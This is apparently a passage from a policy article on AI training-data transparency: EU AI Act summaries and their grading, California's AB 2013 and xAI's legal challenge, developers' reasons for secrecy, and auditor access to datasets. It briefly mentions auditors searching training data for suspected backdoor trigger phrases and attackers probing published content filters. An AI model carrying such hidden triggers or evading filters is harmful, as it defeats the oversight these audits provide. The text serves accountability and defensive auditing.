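The summary could reveal more about DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released R1 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish one. It would have to name its web crawler, which it has not done when asked, and list the domains it collected most from. It would also have to name any general-purpose model whose output it had deliberately trained on. This requirement would apply to the roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples that DeepSeek's earlier denials about OpenAI don't clearly cover, but not to the ChatGPT answers that its crawler happened to collect from the web.

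All of this depends on how fully DeepSeek fills in the form. It has already published a summary for its newer model, V4. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that grades these documents from A+ to F, gave the V4 summary a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

### Who has complied

Few developers published summaries at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five after an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026. These came from four developers, all with small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any.

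By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 training-data summaries. The lab had graded 64 of them, using 242 measures that Blankvoort and colleagues had developed. The grades cover transparency, meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness, meaning whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it.

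Only six summaries got an A or A+ for transparency, all from European organisations: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got D+ for usefulness. The summary for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models got B for transparency and C+ for usefulness, and Microsoft's for Phi-4 got the lowest grades, D and F.

The lab grades the summaries by its own standard, mostly on how well they serve people enforcing their rights, such as authors. A safety auditor might rank them differently, but a vague summary is of little use to rights holders or auditors.

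The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it couldn't find one, including gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release. This count is preliminary and may be too low, because Moonshot and Alibaba, two of the biggest open-weight developers, aren't on any of the lab's lists.

The AI Office could not penalise anyone for a missing summary until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and ask developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether developers have filled in the form properly, but it doesn't check their claims about training data work by work.

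Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. That week the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the training-data summary, how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the people most likely to reveal a dataset that a developer left out of its summary.

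The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Office still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, including those on training-data summaries, on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

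California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics. These include the data's sources, when the developer collected it and whether collection is continuing, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). The EU's form goes further in one respect that matters to auditors, because its thresholds determine which datasets and domains a developer must name.

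Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training-data disclosure law took effect. It argued the law violates its rights under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. In a later motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for building models like its own.

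In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. xAI had argued that the state would be taking its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found this claim too abstract. The lawyer Loring (2026) points out that the judge ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional.

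xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief in support of the law, arguing that large companies hold an information monopoly over how their systems work. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a policy group that also supports the law, Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, and the court's opinion was due later in the year.

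xAI has published a training-data summary for Grok 4.5 under the EU's rules, which the AI Accountability Lab graded C for both transparency and usefulness. Its publication makes it harder for xAI to argue that any summary would destroy its trade secrets, though it doesn't prove that California's demands would be harmless.

### Why developers withhold data

Trade secrecy is the reason developers give most openly for withholding training data. In its lawsuit over California's training data law, xAI said its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). CAIDP objects that much of this supposedly secret material belongs to the people xAI obtained it from. That is a fair objection about the documents themselves, but a developer's choice of documents and their proportions can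 still be valuable. The European Commission accepts this, so its form doesn't ask for the exact mixture. Ai2 publishes its mixture and NVIDIA publishes much of its own, but Ai2 is a non-profit and NVIDIA mainly sells chips, so their example doesn't show that a company selling access to its best model could do the same without hurting its business.

Copyright limits republishing, which is a good reason for developers to withhold the text of a book, but not its title. Developers may also fear that naming their sources will invite lawsuits. EU lawmakers didn't accept that fear as a reason to withhold the names, since one purpose of the training-data summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

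Personal data is a stronger objection to publishing the full text. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, and nobody can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it. Privacy filters like Ai2's help, but none catches everything. Publishing only a list of domains would expose very little about anyone.

Hazardous content differs from the others because the developer's precautions create the danger. A developer that removes documents about dangerous biology from its training data ends up with a collection of them. Publishing that collection would be reckless, but an auditor has to see some of it to know what the filter caught. Publishing only the filter is less risky, although attackers could then test their text against it, as they could with Ai2's filters.

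### Showing the data to vetted auditors

All four reasons for not publishing data apply much less strongly to showing it to a few auditors bound to secrecy. Those auditors could search for a suspected trigger phrase or check what a filter removed without releasing anything. EU law already has a model for such access in the Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers a way to study the internal data of very large online platforms.

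Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the Commission must protect trade secrets that it learns while enforcing the Act. But the enforcement powers in the Commission's guidelines do not expressly include a right to search training data, and a developer might answer a request for information with only a description of the data. Euractiv reports that the Commission has also asked some developers of the most advanced models how much access they give outside evaluators. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

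Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, supports access but doubts that it is enough. Developers still decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. Auditors in a company's offices would also depend on the company for the data, and would need a certified training record to confirm that it was the data used in training.

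Permission to search a private dataset would also not be enough for auditors to repeat experiments like the Georgia Tech team's or Goodfire's, because they would need checkpoints, computing power and enough time from the company as well. If somebody discovers a new trigger phrase two years after the audit, outsiders can search Olmo 3's data for it the same day. To have a private dataset searched, they would have to persuade the company to let an auditor back in, and the company would need to have kept the data.
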